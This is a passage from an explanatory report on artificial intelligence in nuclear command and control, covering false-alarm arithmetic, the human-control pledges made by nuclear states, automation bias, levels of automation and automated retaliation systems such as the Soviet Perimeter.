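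The assumed likelihood of an attack before any alarm sounds matters just as much. If a crisis made real attacks 100 times as common among the signals, a single alarm would mean a 50% chance of a real attack. Petrov lowered his estimate because he doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. A program that reports a probability also needs a starting assumption, and no record of past attacks can supply it.

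Data fusion therefore helps when it combines sources that fail for different reasons, such as infrared satellites and radar, but it misleads when the sources only look independent. Two classifiers may have learned from the same flawed data, or two intelligence reports may rely on the same language model's summary. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that errors could spread this way between connected systems, including conventional ones, without nuclear decision-makers knowing that AI had shaped what they were reading. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. An enemy trying to deceive the system would also try to fool the satellites and the radar at once, so the arithmetic for independent errors would no longer apply.

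The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in the warning system's own computers. No radar or satellite had mistaken something harmless for a missile, so a better missile classifier would not have prevented either alarm. In 1979 the training tape supplied all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, and Lin thinks that an AI combining those data would almost certainly have treated them as real. But a program reading directly from the sensors, which had detected no attack, might have exposed the mistake. In 1980, software that monitors equipment might have found the faulty chip, as long as it did not rely on that chip.

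### Judging systems that outsiders cannot examine

Lin offers a way to compare uses of AI without knowing the secret details. A use is less risky if more of these conditions hold:

- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear truth to check it against;
- the rest of the system still works without the AI;
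- independent safeguards can limit the worst failures.

Predicting when a part will wear out does well on nearly all of these. Missile classification does well on the fourth but badly on the first and third. Peters's forecasts do badly on the fourth, because Lin considers judgements about intent inherently risky for AI, though planners could take their time reviewing the forecasts before a war. Rerouting leaves little time for review, but engineers can check the results and keep the old routes available.

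The danger also depends on a country's forces. Lin observes that a false warning would matter less to a country without silo-based missiles to launch on warning, but takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles.

Lin writes that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. Mineiro told the PONI audience that AI was already used throughout almost all of NC3. Eight months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into NC3. Mineiro used a broad definition that included chip design and signal processing. This may explain much of the difference, but outsiders cannot check what explains the rest.

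They also lack real figures to replace the invented ones above for how often American sensors raise false alarms and how often two of them fail for the same reason. They cannot calculate a rate from the known incidents, because nobody outside government knows how many others there were. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that the Pentagon measure how AI performs under simulated attack and with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Realistic tests could require highly sensitive military data, so the public might never learn the results.

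## Whether a human decision on launch is a sufficient safeguard

Outsiders cannot check how AI performs in NC3, so governments have offered the simpler assurance that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Specialists call this keeping a human in the loop. Few people in the debate want to give this up, but they disagree about how much protection it provides when software has shaped what that person knows.

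### Why keep a person there

Neither leaders nor AI models have many past nuclear crises to learn from, as Su, Wan and colleagues note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025). Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that using nuclear weapons is a political decision. A president has to consider both which targets a strike would destroy and whether the other country would fight on afterward. Vaddi argues that the United States could have handed its war plan to a computer long ago if calculation were enough.

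The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, objected that AI may soon do much intelligence and targeting work better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old". Vaddi thought that was probably right. The argument from political judgement is therefore strong for the president's decision but weaker for the analysis behind it.

Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student in robotics and AI, discusses accountability in a chapter of Ahmed, Badu and colleagues' *On the Horizon* (2025), PONI's collection of papers by younger specialists. Military commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what follows, so Fishberg concludes that they should not deploy a tool whose risks they cannot grasp. Punishing someone after a nuclear war would achieve little, so accountability matters more beforehand, when it gives officers a reason to demand proof that a system works. It can also be unfair, since an operator may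 take the blame for a fault that the designers built in.

The third argument is that people can doubt a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. But Petrov assessed warnings and had no authority to launch. His case supports keeping people in the warning process, and a rule that protected only the final decision would have allowed software to replace him.

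The Petrov incident is also a single case that ended well. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have launched if Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, or how many other officers would have believed it. He doubted the warning partly because the system was new, and an officer who had seen the same software perform well for ten years would have less reason to doubt it. He also reasoned that a real attack would involve more missiles, which could be wrong if an enemy began with a small attack. Vaddi says nuclear states have since tried to build systems in which safety never depends on one person in Petrov's position.

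### The pledges

The American pledge began as a minor addition to a policy document. Chris McGuire, who worked on it at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he proposed it in mid-2021. He recalled that Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and that it got through almost because they had more pressing concerns. By late 2024 governments had issued four main texts, none of them legally binding.

| Text | Governments | What people must control |
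|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, July 2022 | France, UK, US | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | US | The same, for the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Many, including France, Pakistan, the UK and the US | Actions concerning nuclear use |
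| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | China, US | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

Vaddi recalls that Britain and France followed the American review later in 2022, but the three governments' joint paper came out before the public version of the review. Shanahan points out that the joint paper does not mention AI. A draft of the State Department's 2023 declaration on military AI had similar wording about nuclear weapons, but the published version left it out.

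China did not sign the Seoul document (Fortune, 2024). Biden and Xi met in Lima two months later, on 16 November. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) both record that the presidents wanted to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

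The American readout also calls for prudent and responsible development of military AI, but the Chinese one does not. Vaddi would not call the result an agreement, though he considers getting the same sentence into both readouts a success by the standards of US-Chinese arms control.

### Why there is no P5 version

Bailey Schiff writes in *Strategic Trends 2025*, the PONI volume by Adamopoulos and colleagues, that the Biden administration wanted the P5 to adopt the American, British and French position jointly, but the effort stalled as relations between the five worsened. Russia declined to make such a commitment, and China endorsed the principle in a 2024 working paper but limited it to conventional operations.

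That limit cannot describe China's whole position, because the sentence in China's readout from Lima is specifically about nuclear weapons. Schiff does not mention the Lima statement when discussing the norm. But Schiff is right to question whether China will apply the principle to NC3 systems. China has accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons but has promised nothing about the warnings and advice that inform it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the United Nations, calls for human control of "relevant weapon systems" and does not mention nuclear ones.

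Bad relations are only part of the explanation, since they did not stop China from making the statement with the United States. Russia's refusal probably mattered more. Su and colleagues found no clear official Russian position on AI and nuclear weapons, although Russian experts broadly favour human control. In talks on autonomous conventional weapons, Russia has called it inappropriate even to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". Lindsay Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, warns that very general talks about AI could weaken what consensus remains on reducing nuclear risks.

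### US law and the position in late 2026

Congress has written part of the principle into law. Under section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which Fishberg quotes, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Vaddi told ChinaTalk that Congress has also encouraged using AI to support decisions, including by combining sensor and intelligence data, while telling the Pentagon not to add risk to strategic forces.

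Vaddi points to a requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a decision on nuclear use. He thinks this goes further than the diplomatic pledges because it would also apply to a regional commander to whom the president had delegated a decision. Fishberg treats section 1638 as a policy statement, and neither he nor Vaddi describes a test that an AI system would have to pass.

The American commitment was still in place in 2026. Vaddi cited a Pentagon spokesperson who said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and that nobody was considering a change. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) described "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear states and gave the Lima statement as its example.

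Meanwhile, the military has been using more AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the current head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission. The pledges do not forbid this. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, considered it unrealistic in 2025 to expect China and the United States to limit AI in NC3, even if they keep to the Lima statement. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (September 2026), Shanahan said he hoped a coming meeting between Trump and Xi would begin turning the principle into concrete measures.

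### What a leader knows when deciding

Shanahan mainly objects that the pledges deal with the easiest danger. Almost everyone can see why a machine should not launch nuclear weapons, and governments can forbid it fairly easily. In his September 2025 article he worried more that AI far from the launch decision, in conventional sensors, intelligence reports and planning tools, could give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

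Suppose image-recognition software mistakes a convoy for mobile missile launchers leaving their base. A language model includes the sighting in a summary, and an analyst who reads the summary raises the estimated risk of attack. The president then hears that enemy missile forces are dispersing. People have approved every step, but nobody has rechecked the original image. Shanahan writes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

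Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to study these indirect effects now, with teams that deliberately try to make the systems fail. He accepts that some of the effects may not differ much from problems that existed before AI. Vaddi thinks scholars may have paid a little too much attention to cyberattacks and planted information, given how slowly AI is entering nuclear decision support. McGuire notes that AI can also help detect false material. Shanahan does not measure how often such errors would reach a president, so his article is better evidence that the pledges leave a gap than of the gap's size.

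The 2022 pledges partly cover the steps before a launch decision, because they include actions critical to "informing" one. But Su and colleagues note that governments have not specified which actions these are. McGuire reads the commitment narrowly. He wants AI throughout NC3, with the president keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons first. He also expects that AI might make some later decisions on use once a nuclear war had begun. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Posture Review, which covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

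Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the gap more serious. Su and colleagues describe how people can come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement. Fishberg explains that the risk grows when a system seldom needs correcting, because its operators get little practice at catching mistakes. He gives the example of a shop assistant with a barcode scanner, who would read barcodes slowly and badly but easily notices when the screen shows the wrong product. The assistant can compare the screen with the product in their hands, whereas a president has no direct view of a missile launch.

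Human control therefore depends on three separate things:

- **Authority.** The weapons cannot be launched unless a person gives the order. The coded locks and strict procedures that Rodgers praises protect this.
- **Evidence.** The person, or an adviser, can examine the sensor data or a source that does not depend on the same software.
- **Time.** The person can ask questions, hear a dissenting view and still reject the recommendation before it is too late.

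All four pledges cover authority. The broader ones touch on evidence but don't say what a leader must be able to see, and none sets a minimum time for the decision. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, cited by Su and colleagues, said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A person could formally make a decision in that time but could hardly examine any evidence. Giving leaders more time would mainly require changes in policy, such as ending plans to launch missiles before an attack lands.

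### Fishberg's levels of automation

Fishberg's chapter appears in the contents list under a title about trust, blame and arms control, but its subject is NC3. It is a conceptual paper and reports no experiment. Fishberg adapts a scale from self-driving cars to describe how much of the work software does:

- **Level 0:** conventional software raises an alert when a signal crosses a set threshold.
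- **Level 1:** machine learning finds more complex patterns in numerical sensor data.
- **Level 2:** AI summarizes information for analysts.
- **Level 3:** AI recommends actions, using information that an operator has supplied.
- **Level 4:** AI gathers the information and recommends actions, and a person approves them.
- **Level 5:** AI controls the whole process, including launch.

Fishberg uses figures from the car industry to show why testing alone cannot establish trust. Human drivers have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a death per hour of driving. To show that a car is 1,000 times safer, engineers would need to test it for about a billion hours, or more than 110,000 years. For 95% confidence, they would need about three billion hours without a death. They would have to start again after any change to the software.

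He prefers formal verification, in which engineers describe a system mathematically and prove that it always meets a stated requirement, such as keeping a car at least a metre from other vehicles. This can work at Level 1, where the data are numerical. But the proof is useful only if the description is accurate and the requirement is the right one. Engineers might prove that a detector flags every signal of a certain shape without proving that the signal came from an attack.

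Nobody can write an equally exact requirement for a fair summary or a wise recommendation. Levels 2 to 4 therefore depend heavily on people checking the output, and Fishberg thinks automation bias is the main danger at those levels. He warns that operators at Level 4 could become "mere rubber stamps". A Level 4 system would still comply with the Biden-Xi statement, because a person approves the launch.

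Fishberg suggests independent audits and rival systems that challenge each other's conclusions, though he admits that nobody yet knows how best to arrange this. Such checks would give leaders better evidence but, unless they ran quickly, less time to decide.

### Could automation make a nuclear threat work?

The argument so far assumes that governments want human control but may fail to preserve it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give one reason a government might want to give it up. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. If a machine would carry out the threat automatically, the leader's fear of retaliation would no longer prevent the attack.

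Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens NATO countries, including Britain, with nuclear attack if they come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous and present the result as a warning that states may be tempted to build them.

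The experiment measured reactions to a hypothetical crisis. In a real one, NATO would have to judge whether the system existed and whether Russian leaders had kept a secret way to switch it off. Russia would also have to define the trigger, and the software would have to distinguish NATO intervention from a supply flight or a border skirmish. A mistake could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

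The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz write that it monitored for a nuclear attack and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if it could not reach the leadership. A person still made the final decision, so a pledge of "human control" might permit a system like Perimeter unless the pledge also specified which person must decide.

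Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter an attack. McGuire disagrees. He says Russia automated because it did not trust its people to carry out a launch order, whereas the United States has trained its crews to do so and planned extensively for the loss of its leaders. He thinks automation would add substantial risk for little benefit. His reasoning rebuts the case for automating to guarantee retaliation, but it doesn't remove the temptation that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, because a government that wants to frighten an opponent into backing down may regard the added risk as useful. Fishberg warns that if one country automated its launch decisions, others might follow with less reliable systems, an objection that applies to both uses.
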